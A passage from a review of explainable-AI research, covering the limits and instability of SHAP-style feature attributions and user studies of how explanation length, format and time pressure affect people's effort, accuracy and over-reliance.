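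Overlapping inputs also make explanations change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of them can match each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and retraining it on the same data with a different random seed can change which of the two ranks as more important. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had some unstable rankings.

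This result concerns scores averaged over many cases, so it applies only indirectly to the panel for one purchase. Caraker and colleagues also write that it is "not a criticism of SHAP", which describes each model correctly. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting inputs that can substitute for each other as tied. This describes the data better, but a reviewer is checking the output of one model, and the average could be wrong for that model.

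### What the impossibility theorems prove

The examples so far show that SHAP fails on some models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, this failure is general. Their theorem covers any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, it scores each input by that input's function alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference case to the real one.

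The theorem limits how reliably SHAP scores can distinguish between two kinds of local behaviour. Suppose a loan applicant has a rule for using the scores to decide whether the model's output would rise or fall if her income went up a little. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise a rising output at least 70% of the time, whichever model the bank uses, then it cannot be guaranteed to recognise a falling output more than 30% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a biased coin.

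When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP score is the prediction minus the model's average output. Suppose a model that uses only income gives an applicant earning £40,000 an output of 0.60, and its average output is 0.50. Income then gets a score of +0.10. If the model's outputs change only for people with very different incomes, and the average rises to 0.65, the applicant's income score becomes −0.05, though the model treats everyone near £40,000 as before. A designer can therefore give income any score, whatever the model does near the applicant, by changing its outputs for people with very different incomes.

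Two assumptions make this possible. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the reference data must lie outside that neighbourhood. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks have this flexibility. SHAP works properly on linear models because they lack it. The formal proof uses sloping lines, which a random forest can't reproduce exactly, but the income example works equally well with steps.

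Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues, for instance, summarise it as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both properties. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every explanation is useless. A bank's actual model might not be a worst case, but the applicant can't tell from the scores alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, then checked the predictions by changing the input by up to 10% of its range. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple measures of local slope did much better on some of the tests, though no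 method beat guessing on images. The networks were small, and the study didn't test tree-based models, so it doesn't show how well SHAP would do on the retailer's forest.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of related inputs, and suggests scoring groups instead of individual inputs. In the example of the foreign card and foreign address, a score for the pair could at least prompt the analyst to consider them together.

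### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works from samples) and four methods based on a model's local slopes. On a neural network with seven inputs about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposed rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words held the same position in both lists for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The correlation between two of the slope-based methods, which scored single pixels, was almost zero.

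In interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same decision disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. At least one of those explanations must mislead a reader who takes the sign of the score literally.

Sarpong and Commey argue that both can still be correct, because the methods may measure different things. In Model 1 above, A and B get 0.30 each when the purchase is compared with one that has neither warning sign. When it is compared with a purchase from an account that is also new, A gets nothing and B, the address mismatch, gets the full 0.60. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to choices about how a method divides the joint effect of several inputs and how it treats related inputs.

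Some disagreement between attribution methods is noise, because LIME and sampled versions of SHAP rely on random draws and can give different scores when run twice on the same case. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking that two methods explain the same output with the same inputs and baseline, and measuring each method's sampling error, before treating a difference as meaningful.

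They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature attributions. Its items include the output and its units, the baseline, the treatment of missing inputs, the number of samples, tests of faithfulness and the known ways the method can fail. The checklist is written for researchers and is not an agreed standard, but the designer of a fraud panel could still settle most of the items in advance and show the baseline and units on the screen.

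### Which questions the scores can answer

Defenders of feature attribution can accept all of these examples. Sarpong and Commey attribute the failures to people using a method to answer questions it wasn't designed for. SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and the baseline among the features, and it does so exactly, following stated rules. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that this division rarely suits the uses people propose for the scores, and advises against using them outside narrow settings where they have a clear meaning.

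When a model adds up a separate function of each input, as a GAM does, the difference between two SHAP scores for an input is exactly how much the output changes when that input changes. Günther and colleagues show that this is approximately true if the model is close to additive among cases similar to the one under review, and that a provider can check for this. The guarantee is strongest for models that a person could read directly, which somewhat weakens the case for SHAP.

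A non-zero score can also prove that the model uses an input somewhere. This holds if SHAP draws missing inputs independently and calculates the scores exactly, because an input that the model never uses then always gets zero. An auditor who finds such a non-zero score for a patient's ID number has found a real fault, much as LIME exposed the classifier that relied on "Posting". This inference doesn't depend on the size or sign of the score, so most of the misreadings don't affect it.

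Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing an input and rerunning the model to find out what would happen if that input were different. With one extra run, the analyst could see whether A matters in model 1 or model 2. Broader questions require more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten inputs at once, with over 90% reliability, could take about 20,000. A what-if button on a fraud screen would need far fewer, but the analyst would have to know which input to try.

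Günther and colleagues propose keeping the scores and adding an "explanation card", in which the provider states which conclusions can safely be drawn from them. For the heart-disease model, the card plots the age scores of similar patients between two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge how a different age would change the prediction. The doctor doesn't need to know the mathematics, but the card adds another chart and several sentences to every explanation.

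## Experiments on longer and more complex explanations

To measure the burden that extra material places on readers, experimenters have given people the same task with explanations of different sizes. In two of the most detailed studies, researchers at Harvard University and Google asked people to follow rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens.

### Rules about aliens

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first version of the experiment, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) expanded it. Both used *decision sets*, which are lists of if-then rules. A decision set can be a model in its own right or an approximate explanation of a more complex one. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length and structure. The questions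 were about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and each question concerned a new alien.

Here is a shortened set, modelled on one of the meal questions:

- coughing or checking the news → windy
- snowing or laughing → vegetables and spices
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains

Suppose it is the weekend, the alien is coughing, and the system recommends apples and rice. The participant has to decide whether the recommendation fits the rules. "Coughing" appears in the first rule, so this alien counts as "windy", a concept that exists only in this set. The participant also has to check the second rule, which doesn't apply. The third rule requires both "weekend" and "windy", so it applies, and the alien wants fruit and grains. A glossary on the screen lists the foods in each group. Apples and rice fit, so the answer is yes.

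The 2018 study used only this task, called verification. Lage and colleagues added two more. In forward simulation, participants used the rules to choose a meal themselves. In the counterfactual task, one fact about the alien changed, for example from coughing to laughing, and participants had to say whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommended meal would change too.

For the 2019 study, the researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, three about meals and three about medicines. In each set of three, one experiment varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of items in each conclusion. Another varied the number of new concepts like "windy" (1, 3 or 5), and the last varied how often the same facts reappeared in different rules. The analysis covered 367 people, because most of the others had failed the practice questions.

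The table gives the average number of seconds that each change added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts on separate lines | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more rule | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more repetition of each fact | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Introducing new concepts and defining them separately each had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Extra rules and longer conclusions had significant effects in only one setting, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

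A new concept slowed participants about six times as much as a new rule, probably because they had to use it. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that every concept affected the answer. Participants could usually skip an extra rule, and coloured text made it easy to see whether a rule mentioned the right facts. This fits element interactivity from cognitive load theory, in which effort comes from items that people must process together. Adding a seventh bar to a fraud panel might therefore add very little work for an analyst, while a note that changes how to read the other six could add much more.

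The researchers had expected separate definitions to help, since they break a long rule into smaller steps. Without the separate definition, the third rule above would read "weekend and (coughing or checking the news) → fruit and grains". This is longer, but the participant can work it out without looking up a definition elsewhere. The sets had three concepts on average, so the definitions added about three lines. At one second each, those lines would account for only three seconds of the 8 to 13 second difference. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may also have made the rules harder to scan.

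The concepts in these experiments were deliberately arbitrary. Nothing about coughing suggests wind, so participants had to look up the meaning. A fraud analyst who sees "address mismatch", by contrast, already knows what it means. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. The result is therefore better evidence against inventing unfamiliar labels than against labels in general.

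Participants also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and made more mistakes on them. In most comparisons, this added more time than any single change to the rules. Unfaithful explanations did not cause the difficulty, because participants had the exact rules in front of them. People who use a SHAP chart to work out what would happen if an input changed face the same kind of question with much less information.

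### Why the cost appeared as time

None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study, but the design made such an effect unlikely. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and set no deadline, so people could keep working on rules they found difficult. The researchers believe these instructions made complexity affect response time instead of accuracy. They also excluded people who failed both rounds of practice questions, partly to remove those who were clicking through for the money, so the remaining participants could already do the task.

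The 2018 study used similar instructions and did find two significant effects on accuracy, both in the medicine setting. Longer rule sets lowered accuracy, as one would expect, but additional concepts raised it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more slowly and carefully. This is possible, but the effect of concepts did not reappear in the larger set of tasks a year later.

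Complexity can cause errors even without a deadline. In an experiment on apartment prices that Lage and colleagues cite, people predicted a model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer. The alien experiments suggest only that careful people with enough time can cope with a longer set of rules. A fraud analyst with one minute per purchase may not have enough time, because three new concepts would take about 18 seconds at the rate in the table.

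### Reading under time pressure

Lage and colleagues expected that, under a time limit, explanations that take longer to use would lead to more mistakes. They had some evidence from pilot tests, in which people who had to answer quickly or within a limit were much less accurate. Participants tended to submit something as time ran out to avoid missing the question. The researchers gave no figures for these tests and didn't say whether accuracy fell more with longer rule sets.

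In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) adapted the alien task to study deadlines. Participants played doctors and used each alien's symptoms and a list of rules to choose one medicine. An AI system recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, one that worked but treated fewer symptoms in 20%, and a wrong one in the remaining 20%. Its explanation was a single intermediate symptom.

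In one example, the alien is thirsty and vomiting, and has bloating, a migraine and brain fog. The system recommends tranquillisers because the alien has low blood pressure. Checking this takes two rules. Brain fog implies low blood pressure, and low blood pressure combined with a migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. But brain fog also implies broken bones, which together with thirst and vomiting call for vitamins. Tranquillisers are the better choice because they account for four of the observed symptoms and vitamins for only three. With the explanation, the participant can quickly confirm that the recommended medicine works. To find out whether another would work better, the participant has to go through the rest of the rules, which is the step they are most likely to skip when time is short.

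The time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each patient. The countdown turned red at zero, but participants could continue working on that patient. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. When the recommendation appeared at the start, participants copied 51% of the system's wrong or second-best answers without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their average time per patient fell from 48 to 39 seconds, while their accuracy scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.72.

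This comparison was flawed because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed. The second experiment therefore gave each of its 316 participants a single 20-minute session, either with or without a clock. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation at the start over-relied on it significantly more under time pressure. Under time pressure, they also over-relied more than participants who had to give their own answer first. However, those who saw the recommendation first were faster, and accuracy was similar across the groups with AI help. Accepting advice quickly also saves time when the advice is right.

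Swaroop and colleagues think that people treat the recommendation as a starting point and adjust away from it, and that a deadline makes them stop adjusting sooner. They cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which extra time made people less likely to go along with the AI system against their own knowledge. They also cite work by Cao and colleagues, which found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

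Over-reliance was also fairly stable within a person. Participants who copied many of the system's mistakes in the first half of the second experiment tended to do the same in the second half, whether or not they were timed. An explanation screen that suits one reviewer may therefore not suit another.

The experiments varied time pressure and when the advice appeared, but always used short explanations. They show that a deadline can increase one kind of error, but not that a longer explanation would make that increase larger. Testing that would require comparing short and long explanations, each with and without a deadline.

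### Curves and bars

Many explanations are charts, and counting lines of text doesn't measure how hard a chart is to read. A GAM normally appears as a page of line graphs, one for each input. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the difficulty of such a page by counting *visual chunks*, the sections of a curve between changes of direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three.

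Cognitive-GAM (COGAM) reduces the number of chunks in a GAM by smoothing the curves, replacing each nearly straight one with a single bar, and dropping the least useful inputs. A designer can then choose from a range of models between a full GAM and a simple bar chart. In simulations on four datasets, COGAM produced models for two of them that were about as accurate as the full GAM and had about as few chunks as the bar chart. On another dataset, reducing the number of chunks lowered accuracy.

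Abdul and colleagues tested how chunks relate to effort by timing 305 people as they studied charts with 4, 8 or 12 inputs until they thought they could remember them. Reading time rose with the number of graphs, and straight lines took longer to read as separate graphs than as bars in one chart. But the number of chunks per curved graph hardly varied, so the test gives little evidence about whether a more winding curve takes longer to read.

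The main study compared three explanations of a model that predicts house prices from 12 inputs: a full GAM, a bar chart and a COGAM version between the two. Each of 398 people studied one of them, then reproduced parts of it from memory by drawing curves and setting bar lengths. The full GAM took longest to read and people remembered it worst. The COGAM version was as quick to read and as easy to remember as the bar chart.

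The researchers then put the explanation back on the screen and asked how much the price would change if an input changed. This reversed the order of the groups, with the full GAM group making the smallest errors, followed by the COGAM group and then the bar chart group. Readers can find two values on a curve and compare them, but a bar gives a multiplier that they have to apply. One participant complained that the bars left them "doing a large portion of the math".

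The what-if result matters more for reviewers than the memory test, because they normally have the explanation in front of them when they decide. A page of curves could be worth the extra reading time if a reviewer often needs to know what a different input would do. If the reviewer only wants to know which inputs to check, the bars may be enough. Participants' ratings of mental effort wouldn't have helped a designer choose, since they were high for all three versions and didn't differ significantly.

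To reach the main study, people had to score at least 80% on a test of reading charts, and only 398 of the 1,858 who attempted the survey passed. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay people aren't well enough prepared to interpret explanations like these. The difference between a bar chart and a full GAM might well be larger among people who failed the test.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked more closely at the shape of the curves. They took 144 graphs from GAMs fitted to real data, removed the labels, and asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of each on a scale from 1 to 9. The best single predictor of the average rating was the number of *kinks*, the points where a curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse:

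rated effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because of the logarithm, the first few kinks raise the predicted rating the most. Going from none to one raises it from 1.7 to 2.7, but going from 11 to 12 adds only about 0.1. In one example, three kinds of GAM produced curves for the same input with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, which gives predicted ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. Software that counts kinks could warn a designer when a model meant to be interpretable has produced a curve that is hard to read.

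The formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings, but visual chunks explained almost as much, at 85.7%. Both figures are for ratings averaged over at least 12 people, which reduces the effect of individual differences. When participants chose which of two graphs took more effort, they picked the one with more kinks 75% of the time and the one with fewer kinks 16% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, the graphs had the same number of kinks.

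Kruschel and colleagues also report a preliminary analysis in which more participants made errors when reading values off graphs with higher predicted effort. This is some of the most direct evidence that a more complicated explanation leads to misreading. However, participants read single graphs without context, whereas a reviewer would usually have to combine several.

### Prototypes in place of long lists

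Another way to simplify an explanation is to replace scores with examples. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that ranked lists of dozens of features are too demanding for non-specialists, and that *prototypes* would be easier to understand. A prototype can be a complete typical case, such as a past fraudulent purchase, or a *prototypical part*, which is a small group of inputs with specified ranges. In their example, a floor area of at least 250 square metres, a location within two kilometres of the city centre and a building date of 2020 or later together describe a luxury property.

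The argument is that people naturally judge a case by comparing it with a typical one, and that they can treat several related inputs as a single chunk. An analyst could quickly see that a purchase resembles a known kind of fraud, and a clear mismatch might prompt a closer look. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a study using data such as images, text and audio, in which people preferred examples to feature attributions and understood them better. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people classified cases better with examples than with another kind of representation.

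Karolczak and Stefanowski present no experiment, and they acknowledge that the mental benefits of prototypes remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. They add that a complete case with 500 columns would overwhelm the reader just as a long list of scores would, and so would too many prototypes. Prototypical parts might avoid this, but nobody has yet developed a general way to find them in tables. They recommend using prototypes alongside feature attributions, as a first check before a more detailed one.

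The alien experiments give a reason for caution about prototypical parts, because each part is a new concept made of several conditions, and new concepts slowed people down most. "Luxury property" should be easy because most readers already know the concept. A combination that is useful to a model but has no everyday name would be more like "windy", and the analyst would have to work through its conditions each time.

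### When more detail helps

A short explanation can leave out what a person needs to predict the model. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tested this with an AI system that estimated house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. The simplest explanation gave one amount for each input and applied it to every house. It was easy to learn but inaccurate, because extra space adds more to the price of a large house than to the price of a small one.

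The alternative explanation starts with a list of amounts for ordinary houses, then shows what to add to them for large ones. For houses under 2,500 square feet, each additional 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the estimate. For larger houses, the explanation adds $120,000 to that rate, making it $215,000. The method keeps as many of the other amounts the same as possible, so people have less to learn than with two separate lists.

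The experiment compared this *incremental* explanation with the single list, with two separate lists for small and large houses, and with LIME explanations that gave new amounts for every house. Each of 160 people saw one kind of explanation and predicted the AI system's price for 30 houses, first with the explanation hidden and then with it visible. After each house, they reviewed the system's actual price so that they could learn from it.

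With the explanation hidden, people who had learned from the single list were off by $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for the other three groups combined. They were also less accurate with the explanation visible, off by $145,000 compared with $66,000. The incremental group was as accurate as the group with two separate lists and answered faster. With the explanation hidden, the incremental and single-list groups took 47 seconds on average, while the other two took 56.

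The single list did badly at least partly because it was the least faithful of the four explanations. Its estimates differed from the AI system's by about $68,000 on average, compared with $54,000 for the incremental version. The LIME explanations were the most faithful, at $32,000, but people who had seen them predicted the prices of large houses less accurately than people who had seen either two-part explanation. Each LIME explanation described one house well but gave amounts that might not apply to the next, which is a problem for a reviewer who hopes to learn how a model behaves over hundreds of cases.

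The evidence that the incremental format is easier to remember is weaker. Recall of most amounts didn't differ significantly between the groups. The incremental group did better than the single-list and LIME groups only on the fixed sum that each estimate includes. The participants were also a selected group, since 336 people failed the screening questions.

People's opinions of longer explanations depend on what they have to do with them. Participants in the alien studies rated longer rule sets as harder to use, although Lage and colleagues note that online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. When Bo and colleagues interviewed 14 students, most preferred explanations that changed with the type of house, because a fixed value for every bathroom seemed unrealistic. One student found the fixed amounts more intuitive, and another thought the incremental format would take longer because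 it required more addition. In the main experiment, people rated all four explanations about equally helpful, even though those with the single list had learned much less.

Earlier studies summarised by Lage and colleagues also found advantages in longer explanations. Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of a recommendation system an explanation covered and found that fuller coverage was important for understanding the system. Allahyari and Lavesson found that people sometimes understand larger models better than smaller ones. Bussone and colleagues studied clinical decision support and found that very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. With short explanations or none, people avoided over-reliance but trusted the system less.

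## Measurements of mental effort with and without explanations

Adding an explanation can make a task feel easier or harder. Effort fell most on tasks that people struggled to do without help. The effects were less consistent when people already had the AI system's answer and researchers added only the reasons for it.

### Cooking eggs with an AI system

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 213 people used a virtual egg cooker to try to make a perfect soft-boiled egg. The cooker had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI system recommended values using *Bayesian optimisation*, a method that tests some settings, models the results and uses the model to choose what to test next. The researchers made the recommendations slightly wrong, so participants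 had to adjust them, with five attempts at each egg.

Participants cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three more with an explanation in the form of a bar chart, a rule or a sentence. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. On scales from 0 to 100, average mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 and average effort from 64.3 to 57.7. Both drops were statistically significant, and the format of the explanation made no significant difference.

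The overall workload score was almost the same with explanations (44.1) as without them (44.8), but only because of how one rating was scored. The score is the unweighted average of six ratings, including how well participants thought they had done. They rated their performance higher with explanations (54.4 against 37.4), and the average counted this as extra workload. With that rating reversed, the overall score would have fallen from about 49.0 without explanations to 42.6 with them.

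Practice may explain part of the gain, because the eggs without explanations always came first, although the researchers varied the eggs to limit this effect. The explanations also did more than give reasons. For the ostrich egg, the system recommended a yolk-to-white ratio of 0.8 when the correct value was 0.7, and the explanation in effect told people how to correct this by advising a value between 0.6 and 0.7. A fraud analyst's panel lists what influenced the score, which helps much less in judging whether the score is wrong.

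### What each instrument records

The egg study used the NASA-TLX questionnaire. So did nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a major conference on human-computer interaction, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). People fill it in after a task, so they have to remember how the work felt, and success or failure may affect how they remember it. The original version weighted the six ratings before combining them. Some researchers now take a plain average and others ask only one or two questions, so scores from different studies often aren't comparable.

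Eye trackers don't rely on participants' memory. Pupils widen slightly during mental effort, but they also react to light, so the response to a bright heat map could be mistaken for a change in effort. *Designing for Confidence* recorded the pupils of 19 people as they looked at explanations of image classifications, and ended each trial with a baseline image for comparison. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) used both pupil size and the NASA-TLX to test whether labels about the use of AI made news articles more tiring to read. Neither measure changed noticeably, but reading a news article may be too easy to show whether either can detect a moderate increase in effort.

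Eye trackers also count *fixations*, the short pauses when the eye rests on one spot. A high count may mean that someone is confused, interested or checking carefully, or only that there is more on the screen to look at.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and software uses the recording to estimate workload. EEG can track effort during the task without interrupting the reviewer, but it doesn't show whether the effort went into reading the explanation, examining the case or making the decision. The equipment also makes large samples expensive.

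Response time is much easier to record, but like the other measures, it can make an explanation seem to take little effort to understand when people have ignored it. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often didn't read the explanations in detail, so the researchers asked how to test understanding without prompting people to pay more attention than usual.

### Tasks that are hard without help

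*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) found the largest drop in reported mental effort. The analysis covered 246 medical students who judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. Each student classified one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five kinds of explanation, and rated their mental effort after each X-ray.

| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers | Average time |
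|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| What change would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the model didn't choose the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Which area of the X-ray mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

All five explanations reduced effort significantly, but the comparison may exaggerate their benefit. Students without an explanation scored 49% on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than guessing. The model was right about 96% of the time on its validation images, so these students could probably have done much better by copying its answer. This suggests that they either didn't have the answer or ignored it. If they didn't have it, the table shows the combined benefit of the answer and the explanation.

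In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI system's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four more saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each. This design separates the effect of the explanations from that of the prediction. Feature attributions didn't make people significantly more accurate than the other kinds of help.

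Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the decision to be different, reduced reported effort when the AI system was right, even though people found them harder to understand than feature attributions. This result came from an exploratory analysis.

Displayed confidence had a clearer effect. When the AI system showed high confidence, people found the decision less demanding and followed the system more often. This may be partly because the system was more confident about applications that were easier to judge.

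### Adding reasons to an answer

A fraud analyst, for example, sees the model's score whether or not an explanation is shown, so the most relevant comparison for reviewers is between an AI system's answer alone and the same answer with an explanation.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) compared mental effort with and without explanations in 11 expert controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed changes of course for aircraft that were getting too close to each other. Both versions of the screen showed the new routes and the instructions to give the pilots. One also had a heat map of the other routes the algorithm had considered, both good and bad. EEG recordings showed a significantly lower workload with the heat map in both groups, likely because controllers could see which other turns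 were safe without working this out themselves.

The benefit of an explanation may depend on whether the controller already agrees with the advice. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research in which controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the AI system or had to document a decision. When they expected the advice, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their load.

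Results for breast-cancer diagnosis were less favourable. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose ultrasound images in rounds of ten. The clinicians worked alone in the first round and saw the AI system's diagnosis in the second. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the tumour's suspected location, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location.

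In Rezaeian and colleagues' study, none of the information added to the diagnosis changed mental demand significantly. The largest difference from the diagnosis alone was a drop of 0.18 on a five-point scale. They write that the most detailed version increased mental demand, but in their figures it was slightly less demanding than the diagnosis alone. Stress rose by a statistically significant 0.39 points when the tumour's location was added. But this was one of six comparisons, and the increase was smaller and no longer significant in the next round, which had even more detail. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also have affected the ratings.

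They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that found no significant difference in cognitive load between AI help with and without explanations.

Eye tracking gives some evidence that explanations add work. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists first had only the AI system's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with written reasons and highlighted regions.

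| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations when the dermatologist agreed with the AI system | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Fixations when the dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of melanomas and moles that a dermatologist identified correctly. It improved by a small but statistically significant amount (Cohen's d = 0.29). Scores rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. Seeing the same images a second time may have helped, although Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember medical images well.

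Participants made about three more fixations per image when they saw explanations, and five or six more when they disagreed with the AI system. Some increase with explanations was inevitable because there was more on the screen to look at. A dedicated eye tracker recorded roughly twice as many fixations as the webcams most participants used, but the pattern was the same.

Experience had a clearer effect on how much work the task took than on how much explanations helped. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations in both phases, but they didn't gain more or less accuracy from the explanations. The controllers' workload also fell at both levels of expertise. Neither study found that explanations gave beginners the larger benefit that cognitive load theory would suggest. But neither study included complete beginners, since even the students in the air-traffic study had nearly finished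 their training.

### Comparing one format with another

Other experiments compare explanation formats without testing a condition that has no explanation. They can show which format takes the most mental effort, but not whether any of them takes more effort than having no explanation.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians diagnosed lung conditions using explanations in four formats. Workload ratings were lowest with decision trees, and flowcharts took the longest to use. Diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, but it averaged over 95% even when the AI system was less reliable, so a better format had little room to improve it.

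Showing several explanations at once may take more mental effort than showing only one. The 2026 systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that multiple types of explanation increased cognitive load or slowed people down in some studies. Chanda and colleagues showed only the explanation in which their model was most confident. In an earlier study, dermatologists had seen all of the model's explanations, including the doubtful ones, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Chanda and colleagues think the amount of information may have confused the dermatologists, though they also had more tasks to do in that study.

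### When extra effort is useful

Checking an AI system's answer takes effort, so more effort isn't necessarily bad. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified computer-security alerts with four kinds of explanation. One of these, a what-if panel, described how the recommendation would change under other conditions and sometimes had sliders for testing them.

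| Explanation | Correct answers | NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 37.5 | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reasons | 71% | 42.1 | 16.7 seconds |
| What-if panel | 78% | 58.3 | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 49.6 | 19.1 seconds |

Participants made the worst decisions with the easiest format. With the confidence display alone, 42% said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted them without question. With the what-if panel, participants spent about seven seconds per alert inspecting the explanation and were significantly more accurate than with either of the simpler formats.

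Some of that effort was probably avoidable, because people were at least as accurate with the combined format as with the what-if panel. The combined format was also significantly less demanding. It let people open the written reasons only when they wanted them, so they could skip them when an alert was obvious. The study was small, with only four alerts per person in each format, and Rajhans, who works for a security company, describes its design advice as preliminary.

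Low effort can be a warning sign. Herm cautions that quick answers may come from over-reliance, and the X-ray experiment didn't test whether students could detect the model's mistakes. Answers that students rated as less demanding were usually more accurate, but those rated "extremely low" in effort weren't the most accurate. Herm suggests that people may become careless when a task demands too little. The general link between lower effort and higher accuracy doesn't prove that effort caused mistakes, since an unhelpful explanation could make a task both harder and more error-prone.

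The breast-cancer clinicians took longer when the AI system's confidence was below 90%, which makes sense if they were working harder on doubtful cases. Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance. That result is hard to interpret because they list a drop of 1.5 percentage points at high confidence as significant, but a drop of 8.7 points at low confidence as not significant.

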